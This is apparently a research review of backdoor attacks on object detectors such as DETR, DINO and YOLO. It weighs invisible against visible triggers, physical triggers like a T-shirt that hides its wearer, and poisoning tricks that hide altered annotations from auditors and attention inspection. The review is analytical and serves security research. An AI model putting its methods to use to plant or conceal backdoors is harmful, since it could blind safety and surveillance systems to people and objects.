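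DETR has several kinds of attention. For an image with 400 cells and 100 object queries, each attention head in an encoder layer computes 400 × 400 = 160,000 weights between cells. In a decoder layer, a head computes 100 × 400 = 40,000 weights between queries and cells, and 100 × 100 = 10,000 among the queries. Encoder attention relates parts of the scene to each other, while decoder attention relates a possible object to the places that show it, so a trigger could change one a great deal and the other hardly at all. A reference to "the attention map" of a DETR is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the layer and kind of attention, and an inspector may choose a different map from the attacker.

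In DINO, attention in even a single layer is hard to compare between images, because the network computes new sampling points for each query on every image. A query could have the same attention weights on two images but sample different parts of the scene, and the distance between the weights would still be zero.

### Queries that swap objects

Decoder attention is also hard to compare between clean and triggered images, because object queries are interchangeable. Suppose one query attends to a dog on the left of the clean image and another to a car on the right. If the two queries swap roles in the triggered image, the detector outputs the same boxes and attends to the same places overall, but a query-by-query comparison would still show two large differences.

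Bipartite matching can cause such a switch during training. In the earlier example, the dog was assigned to query 42 because its matching cost was −0.4, lower than query 17's −0.1. If a trigger lowered query 42's probability for "dog" from 0.6 to 0.2, its cost would rise to 0 and the dog would go to query 17. A loss that compared query 42's outputs on the clean and triggered images would then compare a slot that has an object with one that has none. A loss that compared the queries matched to the dog would compare two different slots, and its value would jump whenever the matching changed. If the attacker had deleted the dog's annotation, no query in the triggered image would be matched to the dog, so there would be nothing to compare.

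The problem could be worse in DINO, whose queries start from the encoder's highest-scoring cells. If a trigger pushed a new cell into third place, every cell from the old third onward would move down one place, and 898 of the 900 queries could start from a different location. The BadDet+ penalty avoids this problem because it is computed on one image at a time, with the annotated box as its reference, whereas an attention term has to compare two images. None of the attack papers discussed here measures how often queries switch objects when a trigger appears, so the size of the problem is unknown.

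### When the attack itself should change attention

A classifier outputs a label without a location, so it can in principle change that label from "dog" to "cat" while attending to the same part of the picture. A detector also outputs each object's location, and some attacks change that location.

Misclassification is the most similar to attacking a classifier, because the box stays where it was and the query can keep attending to the car while it predicts a person. Generation differs the most, because some query has to place a box around a pedestrian on an empty stretch of road, where nothing in the clean image suggests an object. In DINO, moving a box also moves the attention in the next decoder layer, because each layer samples points around the box that the previous layer proposed. A loss term that penalised any change in attention would therefore partly penalise the attack itself.

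When an attack makes an object disappear from a detector's output, keeping the attention unchanged and making it look normal can be different goals. Suppose a pedestrian vanishes from the output, but a query still attends to the head and legs, so the attention map is the same as on the clean image. By PASTA's measure, this would be perfect stealth. But someone who looked at the attention and the boxes together would see a detector attending closely to a person it doesn't report. An image of the same street with no pedestrian would give a map that fits the output better, but that map would be very different from the clean one.

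There appears to be no published test of an attention-stealth term on any object detector. DETOUR, which came from the group that proposed the extension, trains DETR with its ordinary loss. The nearest evidence is a set of heat maps that Lu and colleagues made with Grad-CAM, a method that estimates which regions of an image most influenced a prediction. In a picture of a person between two cars, AnywhereDoor's faint triggers shifted the highlighted regions to the wrong parts of the picture, differently for each attack goal. The heat maps cover only this image and most likely come from Faster R-CNN, the paper's default detector, which has no transformer attention. They do show that an almost invisible trigger can change what a detector responds to enough to be seen in a heat map.

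## Why do most backdoors in detectors use visible triggers?

*DETOUR* (Liu et al.) compares ten attacks, including its own, and eight of them use visible triggers. This may be because a detector can fail to learn a faint trigger, or lose it when the image is shrunk, or because a camera can fail to record it. Researchers may also have copied the stickers of earlier attacks out of habit. The camera explanation has the best support, but it applies only to attackers who can't edit the image file.

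### Faint triggers that seemed to work everywhere

Liu and colleagues tested whether DETR can learn added triggers, which perturb the image instead of covering part of it. They added random patterns, 10 or 50 pixels wide, to the top left corner of the training images and tried a weaker and a stronger version of each. The weaker versions seemed to be better attacks because they succeeded across the whole image, even though the trigger appeared only in that corner during training. The stronger versions did worse away from the corner.

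The weak triggers had damaged the detector. On clean images, a clean DETR and a DETR with a replacement trigger both labelled objects correctly more than 90% of the time, but DETRs with added triggers did so only 40% to 60% of the time. Liu and colleagues conclude that the detector never learned to recognise the trigger. It was trained on many ordinary-looking pictures in which dogs and cars were labelled "person", so it began to label ordinary dogs and cars that way too.

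Suppose the attacker poisons 30% of the images, the rate in *DETOUR*'s main misclassification experiments, and the model can't detect the trigger at all. Then 70% of dogs are labeled "dog" and 30% are labeled "person", but the model can't distinguish the two groups. Its loss is therefore lowest if it gives every dog a 30% probability of being a person, with or without a trigger.

A detector that often mislabels objects without a trigger can still get a high attack success rate, because *DETOUR* counts an attack as successful if one object in the image is wrongly labelled. If a detector labels half of all objects as persons, and an image contains four objects of other classes, the attack "succeeds" in 1 − 0.5⁴ = 94% of such images, with or without a trigger. Researchers therefore need to measure success on untriggered images too, because only the difference between the two rates, which is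 zero here, is due to the trigger.

It is unclear how faint these triggers were, because *DETOUR* doesn't specify which pixel scale its norms refer to. The weaker 50-pixel trigger had an L2 norm of 100. A colour patch of that size has 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500 values, so the typical change per value was 100 / √7,500, or about 1.15. Nobody would notice that on a scale from 0 to 255, but on a scale from 0 to 1, which the paper uses in its notation, it is more than the full range from black to white.

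The patterns were also random. The DETR test shows that a detector can fail to learn a random added pattern. A pattern optimised together with the model, like PASTA's, might work better. Invisible triggers for detectors do exist, for example in *Mask-based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (2024).

### Small triggers get lost

Liu and colleagues also trained a DETR with a 50-pixel trigger in the corner and then resized the trigger in the test images. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

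| Width of trigger in the test | Replacement | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | below 10 | about 20 |
| 50 pixels, as in training | 87 | 76 |
| 100 pixels | about 70 | about 30 |

The added trigger in this test appears to be the weaker 50-pixel trigger from the previous test. If so, the two results are hard to reconcile, because a detector that labeled objects as persons regardless of the trigger should have scored about the same at every trigger size.

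A trigger's size is hard to keep constant because detectors resize their input. *DETOUR* scales every image to 640 × 640 pixels, so a 50 × 50 trigger in a 1920 × 1080 camera image shrinks to about 17 × 30. An attacker who edits image files can allow for this, but one who uses a sticker also has to deal with distance. A sticker that appears 50 pixels wide from 2 metres away appears 10 pixels wide from 10 metres. In the test above, shrinking a replacement trigger that much would cut its success rate from 87% to less than 10%.

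The backbone then shrinks the image further. A 10 by 10 pixel trigger fills only about a tenth of one of DETR's 32 by 32 pixel cells, and Liu and colleagues say that very small triggers are often lost at this step.

Training with several sizes solves part of the problem. Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023) found in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* that fixed trigger sizes were the main cause of low attack success in the real world, so they scaled the trigger to each object's box. Dunnett and colleagues made their blue square a tenth as wide as the object's shorter side, between 4 and 24 pixels, and DINO learned it well. DINO has finer grids than the original DETR, which probably helped.

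A small trigger can therefore work if its colour is strong, but one that is both small and faint is less reliable. *FRBAT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested traffic-sign classifiers by adding a green pattern at 20% opacity to pictures of signs. When the pattern covered 10% of the picture, the attack succeeded more than 97% of the time on all three datasets. When it covered 1%, the success rates fell to 95%, 53% and 6%. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) trained more than 11,000 backdoored classifiers and found that trigger size mattered more than the share of poisoned images.

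Triggers that rely on fine detail may also be harder for detectors to learn. Dunnett and colleagues replaced their blue square with red and yellow ones, which blend in better with many traffic signs, and misclassification on DINO worked slightly better (96% and 95%, compared with 90%). A multi-coloured square also worked, but DINO's clean mAP fell from about 53 to 49. They suspect that the small square lost its detail at the detector's resolution, which made it harder to learn. Optimised faint triggers such as PASTA's depend on such detail.

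### Patterns that cover the whole image

An attacker could try to make up for a faint trigger by spreading it over a larger area. Blended and SIG, two older attacks on classifiers, cover the entire picture. Blended mixes in a second picture, and SIG adds vertical stripes whose brightness varies as a sine wave. Liu and colleagues tried both on DETR, using a picture of Hello Kitty for Blended. They also tested each trigger in the corner at a width of 50 pixels. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

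| Attacker's goal | Blended, whole image | Blended, corner | SIG, whole image | SIG, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every object becomes a person | 63.5 | 15.4 | 77.4 | 72.4 |
| Every object gets the next class in the list | 48.9 | 23.4 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| One class disappears | 31.5 | 9.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| All objects disappear | 99.0 | 14.6 | 66.1 | 33.5 |
| False objects of one class appear | 69.6 | 36.7 | 70.5 | 70.6 |
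| False objects of any class appear | 75.1 | 56.8 | 81.6 | 74.9 |
| Mean | 64.6 | 26.1 | 60.7 | 52.2 |

Both patterns did much worse than DETOUR's mug, which averaged 94.2% in the corner. But this is weak evidence about invisible triggers, because neither pattern was invisible. Liu and colleagues mixed in the Hello Kitty pattern at 50% strength, which anyone would notice.

The SIG results also look odd, because reducing the trigger from the whole image to a small corner barely changed its success for four of the six goals. A small piece may be enough because stripes look much the same everywhere, or the detector may have made many of these mistakes without any trigger. The drop in clean mAP supports the second explanation for some goals. It fell from 53.75 to 43.63 for the attack that relabels every object as the next class, and to 40.37 for the attack that creates false objects of any class.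 A success rate on untriggered images would settle the question, but *DETOUR* doesn't report one.

A pattern that covers the whole image also can't single out one object. Suppose the attacker wants to change only the car's label to "person" in the earlier street scene. The pattern covers the pedestrian and the stop sign too, and if there were two cars, the detector couldn't tell from the trigger which one to relabel. A whole-image pattern is better suited to attacks on every object, and Blended did best when the goal was to make all objects disappear.

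A whole-image pattern can also target a class, such as cars, because the detector already recognises which objects belong to it. Blended reached only 31.5% when making one class disappear, but AnywhereDoor's optimised pattern reached 91.1% for the same goal on VOC, so Blended's weakness is not a general limit of whole-image patterns. To attack one particular object, however, an attacker has to mark that object, and a distant pedestrian or sign may cover only a few hundred pixels.

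### What a camera does to a faint pattern

Most published attacks add the trigger by editing an image file. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) calls this a strong assumption, because the attacker must be able to edit the input while the system is running. Someone who wants to fool the detector in a passing car usually can't do that. They have to put the trigger into the scene, where printing, distance, light and compression make small changes hard to preserve.

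The first difficulty is printing the trigger. An added trigger slightly brightens or darkens each pixel, but a sticker covers the surface it is placed on. The attacker would have to print a copy of that surface with the small changes included, and the printer's colour errors could easily be larger than those changes.

A fine pattern blurs as it gets further from the camera, because neighbouring points fall on the same pixel and the small differences between them average out. The same averaging happened when Liu and colleagues blurred PASTA's trigger. A plain blue square keeps its colour even as it gets smaller in the image.

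Poor light reduces contrast. If the light falls by half, brightness levels of 100 and 104 drop to roughly 50 and 52, and the camera's random noise can hide the smaller difference. JPEG compression then removes some of what is left. It describes each small block of pixels as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each wave. If it rounds to multiples of 20, a wave of strength 6 disappears, while one of strength 60 is unchanged.

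*DETOUR* (Liu et al.) uses this kind of argument to justify a visible trigger, but doesn't support it with a camera test. The closest evidence comes from *Just Rotate it* (2022), which attacks a classifier and uses the rotation of a traffic sign as the trigger. Large rotations worked about as well outdoors as in edited images, but the success rate of the smallest rotation, 15 degrees, fell the most, by roughly 15% to 40%.

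Visible triggers can also fail on camera. *Detector Collapse* (2024) filmed triggers from 1 to 5 metres away and from many angles, found that fixed patterns became unreliable as the camera moved, and switched to a real basketball. *Backdoor Attacks on Facial Recognition in the Physical World*, an early version of the 2020 paper, found that in face-recognition tests lower image quality weakened most trigger objects but lighting had no effect. Lighting may therefore matter less than the general argument suggests, at least for objects that are easy to see.

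Other visible triggers still worked after image compression and in real-world video. Dunnett and colleagues compressed images to a JPEG quality of 25 out of 100, and their blue square still made DINO and FCOS report the wrong class more than 60% of the time. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) used a T-shirt as the trigger and filmed about 11,800 frames with different movements, distances, angles and lighting. The attack succeeded at or near 100% in most videos.

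A trigger has to be visible to the detector's camera, but not necessarily to people. *Physical Backdoor* (Yin et al., 2024) used temperature as the trigger to attack detectors that use thermal cameras. The attack worked up to 98.38% of the time in tests at a traffic intersection and in a car park.

Wu and colleagues painted signs with fluorescent ink that is transparent until someone shines an ultraviolet lamp on it. By day, the attack succeeded in at least 90% of trials at 1 and 2 metres, but at 3 and 4 metres the lamp no longer made the pattern clearly visible. At night, it succeeded in 50% to 100% of trials at 4 metres, depending on the angle. During the attack, the pattern had to be bright enough for the camera to detect, so people could see it too.

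Printing, distance and light don't limit an attacker who can edit the image file. If a website uses a detector to screen uploaded pictures, for example, the attacker can add a faint trigger after taking the photograph, although the website may still compress or resize the picture.

### From pasted squares to photographed signs

*On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compared digital and physical triggers on several types of detector, using videos from cars and drones. It found that the usual method, pasting triggers into training images, works against classifiers but did not produce effective real-world attacks on detectors. The paper's own method, MORPHING, adds objects with triggers to empty parts of the training images. Videos on the project page show detectors misclassifying stop signs as 110 km/h signs.

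Dunnett and colleagues later tested several attacks on Doan and colleagues' photographs of real signs with real triggers, after training the detectors on a different set of traffic-sign pictures. The table compares attack success rates for pasted and photographed squares, in per cent, averaged over fixed trigger positions.

| Detector | BadDet+, disappearance, pasted | BadDet+, disappearance, photographed | BadDet, wrong class, pasted | BadDet, wrong class, photographed | MORPHING, wrong class, pasted | MORPHING, wrong class, photographed |
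|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.8 | 59.6 | 93.3 | 79.8 | 60.0 | 76.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.9 | 62.0 | 95.7 | 94.1 | 70.6 | 75.7 |
| YOLOv5 | 93.0 | 65.6 | 96.6 | 82.1 | 66.4 | 73.7 |
| DINO | 97.8 | 85.2 | 94.1 | 79.8 | 22.3 | 42.1 |

BadDet+ made fewer signs disappear on every detector when its solid blue square was photographed in the real world than when it was added to the image file. The drop was about 13 points on DINO and between 27 and 34 points on the three convolutional detectors. A faint trigger would presumably lose more of its effect than the blue square did, but nobody has tested one this way.

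The misclassification results partly contradict Doan and colleagues. BadDet only pastes triggers into training images, yet it beat MORPHING on photographs with all four detectors. Its success rates are misleading for some detectors, though. On Faster R-CNN, 99% of the photographed signs also kept their correct label, so the attack mostly added a second one. On DINO only 22% kept it, so that result is a real counterexample. Dunnett and colleagues trained MORPHING on different data than its inventors used, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

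For disappearance attacks, the claim fits the convolutional detectors much better than DINO. Deleting annotations without changing the loss hid only 15% of photographed signs on FCOS, 1% on Faster R-CNN and 36% on YOLOv5, compared with 70% on DINO.

The drop from pasted to photographed triggers can't be attributed entirely to the camera, because the photographs also show different signs in different places, which alone could change how a detector behaves. Pasting blue squares onto clean photographs of the same signs would separate the two causes, but Dunnett and colleagues report no such test.

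### Habit and test sets

The preference for visible triggers probably comes partly from earlier work on image classifiers. BadNets used a yellow square in 2017, and coloured squares and patches have been standard triggers ever since. The published version of *Detector Collapse* says that researchers had mainly built attacks on detectors by adapting attacks on classifiers. A familiar trigger also makes it easier to compare a new attack with older ones.

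Existing test sets are another reason to use visible triggers. Dunnett and colleagues used a blue square in all their main experiments because that was the trigger on the photographed signs. Anyone who uses those photographs has to train with a trigger that appears in them, and collecting new ones requires putting stickers on signs and photographing them.

Habit can't fully explain the use of visible triggers, because researchers copying from classifier work could also have copied its many invisible ones. Abad and colleagues list several in their survey of earlier attacks, dating from well before most of the work on detectors. Some recent attacks use visible triggers on purpose. *DETOUR* argues for a mug because a camera can record it, and *Phantom* activates its backdoor through interactions between objects in realistic scenes.

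## Have invisible triggers worked against object detectors?

Invisible triggers have worked against object detectors, but only when someone edited the image file. At least three attacks have made detectors miss or mislabel objects by changing pixels so slightly that a viewer should notice nothing, and one of them worked on DETR. *PASTA* (Liu et al.) states that attacks on detectors rely on visible triggers, but it cites only BadDet, which dates from 2022 and predates all three attacks.

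The same group gave nearly the opposite account that month. The abstract of *DETOUR* says existing attacks on DETR rely on "minimal perturbations", which cameras can hardly record. Neither account matches *DETOUR*'s own comparison of attacks, in which most triggers are visible but AnywhereDoor's is not.

### A faint change to one object

In *Mask-based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection*, Jeongjin Shin built a trigger that is both invisible and local, so that an attacker could hide one car and leave the rest of the street alone. The triggered image is

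x + m · g(x)

where x is the original image, m is a mask that equals 1 inside a chosen region and 0 elsewhere, and g is a small network that produces a faint pattern to suit each image. To hide the car in the earlier street scene, the mask would cover the car's box, and every pixel outside it would stay the same.

The attack can change each colour value by at most 0.01 on the two YOLO detectors and 0.02 on Faster R-CNN. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do in such work, these limits are about 2.5 and 5 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale of an image file. Shin trained the pattern network and the detector together, starting with stronger changes and weakening them over time, so the attacker must control training.

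A local trigger is a problem when boxes overlap. If a pedestrian stands in front of a car, the pattern on the car also covers part of the pedestrian, and the detector has to learn to ignore the car but report the pedestrian. Shin dealt with this by putting the pattern on every object that overlaps the first, then on every object that overlaps those, and deleting them all from the annotation. In a crowd, one trigger could therefore spread to many people during training.

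The attack worked on all three detectors, which Shin trained and tested on VOC. It hid 98.3% to 99.9% of objects, changed the class of 95.0% to 96.5%, and created false "person" boxes in 87.1% to 95.2% of attempts. Clean mAP fell by at most 1.2 points. For hiding objects and changing their class, Shin compared each detector's output on the triggered image with its output on the clean image, so objects that the detector missed anyway did not count as successes. Shin did not report how the patterns affect a detector without a backdoor. Faint patterns can also fool ordinary detectors, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the backdoor.

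The pixel limit and some example pictures are the only evidence that people can't see the trigger. Shin points out that changing part of an image can be more noticeable than changing all of it, because the altered region may stand out against a plain background. A pixel limit that works for a pattern covering a whole photograph may therefore not hide the edge of a box against a clear sky.

Shin also ran STRIP, a defence that disturbs an image repeatedly and checks how the predictions change. It detects strong triggers because they keep forcing the same prediction. It missed Shin's triggers, and Shin attributes this to such small changes fading when the image is disturbed. If that is right, the same fragility would probably stop the triggers from working when photographed. Grad-CAM heat maps, however, looked abnormal for all three attack goals.

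### Hidden in training, visible in use

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection*, used an invisible trigger to plant a backdoor and a visible one that can activate it later. Someone who finds one trigger would therefore not know what the other looks like.

The invisible trigger is a faint pattern across the whole image. Li and colleagues represented it as a sum of waves, as JPEG compression does with images, and kept mainly the low-frequency ones. Many older triggers leave fine-grained traces that a program can detect, so Li and colleagues also trained the pattern to fool a classifier built to detect them. They added the pattern to 20% of the COCO training images and set the boxes in those images to zero width and height, as Luo and colleagues had done. After training the detector, they used a second network to search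 for a visible pattern that suppressed the detector's boxes in the same way.

On the backdoored YOLOv5, mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell from 54.7 to 8.5 with the invisible trigger and to 16.4 with the visible one. The abstract reports these drops as reductions of 84.5% and 70.0%. Both figures are for YOLOv5, although the abstract's wording could suggest that one is for YOLOv7. Either trigger lowered mAP by more than 99% on YOLOv7 and by 93% on Faster R-CNN.

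The gap between 84.5% and 70.0% probably means little. Recall on YOLOv5 fell from 49.8% to 0.1% with the invisible trigger and 0.2% with the visible one, so both hid nearly every object. A detector that finds almost nothing should have an average precision near zero, but the remaining mAP is about half the precision (16.8% and 32.6%) in both cases, as it would be if the scoring code drew a straight line from the last measured point to zero precision at full recall. The gap would then come from the few remaining boxes, not from how many objects each trigger hid.

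Li and colleagues also tried the triggers on a YOLOv5 without a backdoor, where mAP fell by less than 4%. This is good evidence that the invisible trigger depends on the backdoor, but weaker evidence that the visible one does, because they designed the visible pattern to suppress boxes on the backdoored detector. A fairer test would be to search for a visible pattern against the clean detector in the same way and compare the results.

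The attack needs a lot of poisoned data. With 1% of the images poisoned, the triggers lowered YOLOv5's mAP by about 4%, no more than they did for a model without a backdoor. The poisoned images are also easy to find despite the invisible trigger, because their annotations contain boxes with no area. A short script could list them all from the annotations alone.

### Why use a visible trigger at all?

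Li and colleagues concede that invisible triggers work only in the digital world and are easy to remove. They argue that visible triggers are more stable in use and can work in physical scenes, but that an inspector may notice them in the training data. They use one of each to try to avoid these weaknesses.

This concession supports the usual preference for visible triggers when a camera is involved. The invisible trigger worked at least as well as the visible one when both were in image files, so the concession does not show that invisible triggers fail at inference. Li and colleagues added both triggers digitally, so they assumed, but did not test, that the visible one works better in front of a camera.

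Papers also disagree about which triggers are invisible. Li and colleagues list a blended Hello Kitty picture as an invisible trigger, while *DETOUR*, by Liu and colleagues, lists the same method as visible. The right label depends on how strongly the picture is blended into the image. Any count of invisible attacks therefore depends partly on how researchers label them.

### A faint pattern on DETR

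AnywhereDoor is the most direct counterexample to the statement in *PASTA*, because Lu and colleagues tested it on DETR. Its trigger is a 30-by-30-pixel tile repeated across the image. The trigger changes each colour value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of 255 levels, which is five times Shin's limit for the YOLO detectors. Lu and colleagues call the triggered pictures "visually identical" to the clean ones, but they don't report a measure of visual similarity or a test with viewers. A regular pattern of that strength might be visible on a plain wall or a clear sky.

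Besides hiding objects, the pattern made DETR draw extra boxes in 98.3% of VOC images and 99.3% of COCO images. It made DETR label objects of one chosen class as another 83.0% of the time on VOC and 59.6% on COCO. When the goal was to mislabel every object, the success rates were 99.6% on VOC and 98.6% on COCO. These last two rates are hard to interpret because Lu and colleagues counted a success whenever the correct label was gone, even if DETR had failed to detect the object at all.

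DETR learned AnywhereDoor's pattern, but the random faint patches in *DETOUR* damaged the model without giving it a working backdoor. This may be because AnywhereDoor's pattern covers the whole image instead of one corner. The pattern may also be stronger than the patches, depending on which pixel scale *DETOUR* uses.

Lu and colleagues also optimised their pattern, but they did not have to do so on DETR. They froze trigger generators trained with Faster R-CNN or YOLOv3, then trained new DETR models on the generators' patterns. The attack still worked, though it was most clearly weakened when it targeted chosen classes and when YOLOv3 was one of the two models. DETR can therefore learn a faint pattern designed for another detector.

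Some faint triggers are harder to remove than Li and colleagues suggest. On Faster R-CNN, AnywhereDoor hid all objects 97.5% of the time without a defence, 97.7% after JPEG compression, and 99.7% after a filter that averages neighbouring pixels. In contrast, blurring removed nearly all the effect of PASTA's single patch on the ImageNet subset. Repeating a pattern across the image may make it harder to remove, although the two tests used different filters and models.

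### Is there a practical way to use it?

Dunnett and colleagues object that AnywhereDoor has no practical deployment strategy. Lu and colleagues do describe one route: the attacker adds the trigger to an image and submits it to the model. That could work against a website that screens uploaded pictures. They also mention live video, but the attacker would have to alter every frame between the camera and the detector, and someone who can do that could also replace the video. The objection therefore holds for a passing car or a security camera.

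Dunnett and colleagues also wrongly call AnywhereDoor's triggers "sample-specific", meaning that each image gets its own. The generator receives only the attacker's goal, and the same trigger works on any image. The term fits Shin's attack, where the network computes a new pattern from each image.

### The invisible attacks compared

The table includes the faint patches from *DETOUR*, which failed, because they are the other test of faint triggers on DETR. The mAP figures for the attacks by Shin and by Li and colleagues use an IoU threshold of 0.5, while those for AnywhereDoor are averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

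| Attack | Trigger in use | DETR-style detector tested? | Image passed through a camera? | False activations on clean images counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin | Faint, in a chosen region | No | No | No; clean mAP fell by at most 1.2 points |
| Li and colleagues | Faint or visible | No | No | No; clean mAP fell by 1.9 points on YOLOv5 and 4.8 on YOLOv7 |
| AnywhereDoor, by Lu and colleagues | Faint, across the whole image | Yes, DETR | No | No; DETR's clean mAP fell by 2.9 points on VOC and 3.2 on COCO |
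| Random patches in *DETOUR*, by Liu and colleagues | Faint, in one corner | Yes, DETR | No | Indirectly; correct labels on clean images fell from above 90% to 40–60% |

None of the papers on the three successful attacks reports how often the backdoor fires on clean images. For AnywhereDoor, frequent false activations are unlikely, because a DETR that mislabelled about half of all ordinary objects, as the one in *DETOUR* did, should have lost far more than three points of clean mAP. But a backdoor that fires by accident on one picture in a thousand would not noticeably lower mAP, and ordinary things such as fabric or a wire fence might resemble a faint repeating pattern.

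### Newer DETR-style detectors

No published attack appears to use an invisible trigger on DINO, RT-DETR or Grounding DINO. Dunnett and colleagues attack DINO with a coloured square, and Raj and Arora attack Grounding DINO with a visible patch placed on objects.

Raj and Arora made their trigger less conspicuous by shrinking it. On the vehicle dataset, a patch half as wide and high as the object's box changed the class 90% of the time, and one a twentieth as wide and high still did so 75% of the time. The smaller patch covers 0.25% of the box, or 10 by 10 pixels on a bus that fills 200 by 200. A person could easily overlook it, but it is still visible because it replaces pixels with strong colours.

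AnywhereDoor's success on DETR makes a similar result on DINO plausible, because a pattern that covers the whole image would be present at every point DINO's attention samples.

### What is true of which attacks

Faint triggers in image files have worked against Faster R-CNN, DETR and three versions of YOLO, although most published attacks on detectors use visible triggers.

The triggers that have worked in physical attacks on object detectors, such as stickers, T-shirts and a basketball, were all visible to the camera, although people could not see one of them, a temperature trigger.

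Most attacks on DETR-style detectors also use visible triggers. The clear exception is AnywhereDoor, which shows that DETR can learn a faint trigger that covers the whole image. PASTA's trigger is a single faint patch, optimised together with the model, and nobody appears to have tried this kind of trigger on DETR.

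## What can stealth mean when the trigger is in plain sight?

PASTA's two kinds of stealth are meant for different audiences. The faint trigger is meant to get past people, and the small change in attention is meant to get past automated inspection. An attack on a detector can involve five audiences, though few attackers have to deal with all of them.

| What the attacker hides | From whom | When it matters |
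|---|---|---|
| The change to the pixels | Someone looking at the triggered image | The attacker edits a picture that people may see |
| The shift in attention | Someone inspecting the model's attention or heat maps | The user examines how the model reaches its output |
| The altered annotations | Someone auditing the training data | The attacker supplies data and someone else trains |
| The odd object | A bystander | The attacker puts a trigger in front of a camera |
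| The backdoor itself | Someone testing accuracy on clean images | Almost always |

An attacker who trains the model doesn't have to hide the annotations. In *DETOUR*, the attacker publishes finished weights, so nobody else sees the poisoned images.

### Invisible or merely inconspicuous

An attacker who edits image files can try to make the trigger invisible, as AnywhereDoor did on DETR. How much this helps depends on whether anyone looks at the images. If a backdoor makes a website's detector miss a forbidden object in an uploaded picture, the picture may never reach a human moderator, in which case a visible patch would work just as well. An invisible trigger is more useful if the website publishes the picture or if moderators check a random sample.

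When a trigger is a physical object in front of a camera, stealth usually means, at best, that people see the object and ignore it. Whether they ignore it depends on where it is, so stealth of this kind can't be measured from pixels alone. A mug that looks ordinary on a desk would look odd on a motorway. Liu and colleagues call their mug "non-anomalous", but they tested it on a detector, not on people.

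### A T-shirt for $3.50

Ma, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Cloak*, bought a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear online for about $3.50. They trained detectors to miss whoever wore it by adding about 500 photographs to the training data, with a box round everyone except the wearer. They preferred a shirt to a hat because security staff may ask people to take a hat off. The paper appears to be an early version of the T-shirt study described above, since both report about 11,800 frames of video.

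In two videos of an indoor crowd, three convolutional detectors (YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet) missed the person wearing the shirt in every frame. The other people in the crowd didn't know about the experiment, so this is the closest any of these studies comes to a test with bystanders, but Ma and colleagues don't say whether anyone remarked on the shirt.

The trigger was quite specific. The detectors still found people who wore the same shirt in other colours, including two colours not in the training photographs. They also found the wearer in a video where everyone walked away from the camera and the bear was out of sight. Clean mAP fell by no more than 0.05 points on any detector, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

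Faster R-CNN was harder to attack. Poisoned data alone hid the wearer in only 14% of frames on average, and Ma and colleagues had to control the training to reach 94%. They made the detector treat the wearer as background more often, and they added a loss term that pushes the backbone to compute similar features for two versions of each poisoned photograph, one with the wearer and one with a grey block in the wearer's place.

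Like PASTA's attention term, this one compares two images, but its target is an image without the person, which suits a disappearance attack better. Ma and colleagues used it to make the attack work and did not test whether it also made the backdoor harder to find.

### Getting the shirt past an auditor

Anyone who checked those 500 photographs could have noticed that one person never had a box. *TransCAB* (2022), a follow-up by the same group, hides the missing boxes by exploiting the way training software shrinks large pictures. The attacker supplies a large photograph that doesn't show the wearer, with correct annotations for everything in it, so an auditor sees nothing wrong. Small changes to its pixels make the wearer appear when the software shrinks it, so the detector trains on a picture that contains a person without a box.

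When the researchers chose which images to poison carefully, the attack needed only 20 poisoned images out of 14,041 to hide the wearer from YOLOv4 in 90% to 94% of video frames on average. When they chose at random, success ranged from 59% to 94%. The attacker must also know how the victim's software resizes images, and an auditor who looked at the shrunken versions would see the wearer.

Dao, Doan and Wong state in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* that existing physical attacks require wrong labels. *TransCAB* is a partial exception because its annotations match the image an auditor sees but not the one the detector receives.

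It also shows that an attack can use a visible trigger, the shirt, after making nearly invisible changes to the training images. In Cheng and colleagues' training images, by contrast, the patches are visible.

### A real basketball

*Detector Collapse* uses a basketball as a trigger to disable a detector completely, either by flooding its output with false boxes or by hiding every object. The attacker controls the training. For the physical test, the researchers ran a backdoored YOLOv5 on footage of triggers at five ranges of angle and five of distance, with 100 frames per range. The table gives success rates in per cent.

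| Trigger | Average over angles | Average over distances | At the greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 26.7 | 27.3 | 0 |
| Hello Kitty picture | 49.7 | 32.9 | 0 |
| Chessboard | 51.6 | 34.7 | 0 |
| Picture of a basketball | 47.9 | 37.6 | 0 |
| Real basketball | 76.3 | 75.0 | 40.5 |

From the best angle, the fixed patterns did about as well as the ball, with success rates of 88% to 95%. The ball did better at oblique angles and longer distances. Part of this advantage may come from the training, because the detector for the real ball learned from many computer-generated variations of a basketball, while the others learned from one fixed pattern. A ball also looks much the same from every side, so the result may not carry over to a mug with a handle.

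*Detector Collapse* also argues that a trigger is easier to find if it has to be close to the error it causes. Someone investigating why a car failed to detect a pedestrian would look at the pedestrian first, and might not think of a ball across the street. A trigger that works anywhere, which is PASTA's aim, would therefore be harder to find even if it were visible.

This attack produced so many false boxes that the detector took roughly 7 to 10 times as long per image. An operator would notice the failure at once, even if nobody suspected that the ball caused it.

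### A person under an umbrella

A trigger can also be an arrangement of two ordinary objects. In *CIS-BA*, it is a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attacker searches the existing annotations for a person whose left and right edges both lie between the sides of an umbrella's box, and whose top edge lies between its top and bottom. For example, if the umbrella's left, top, right and bottom edges are at (100, 50, 220, 120), a person at (130, 80, 190, 300) meets the conditions. If the person moves 40 pixels to the right, their right edge is at 230, outside the umbrella's box, and the backdoor should stay inactive.

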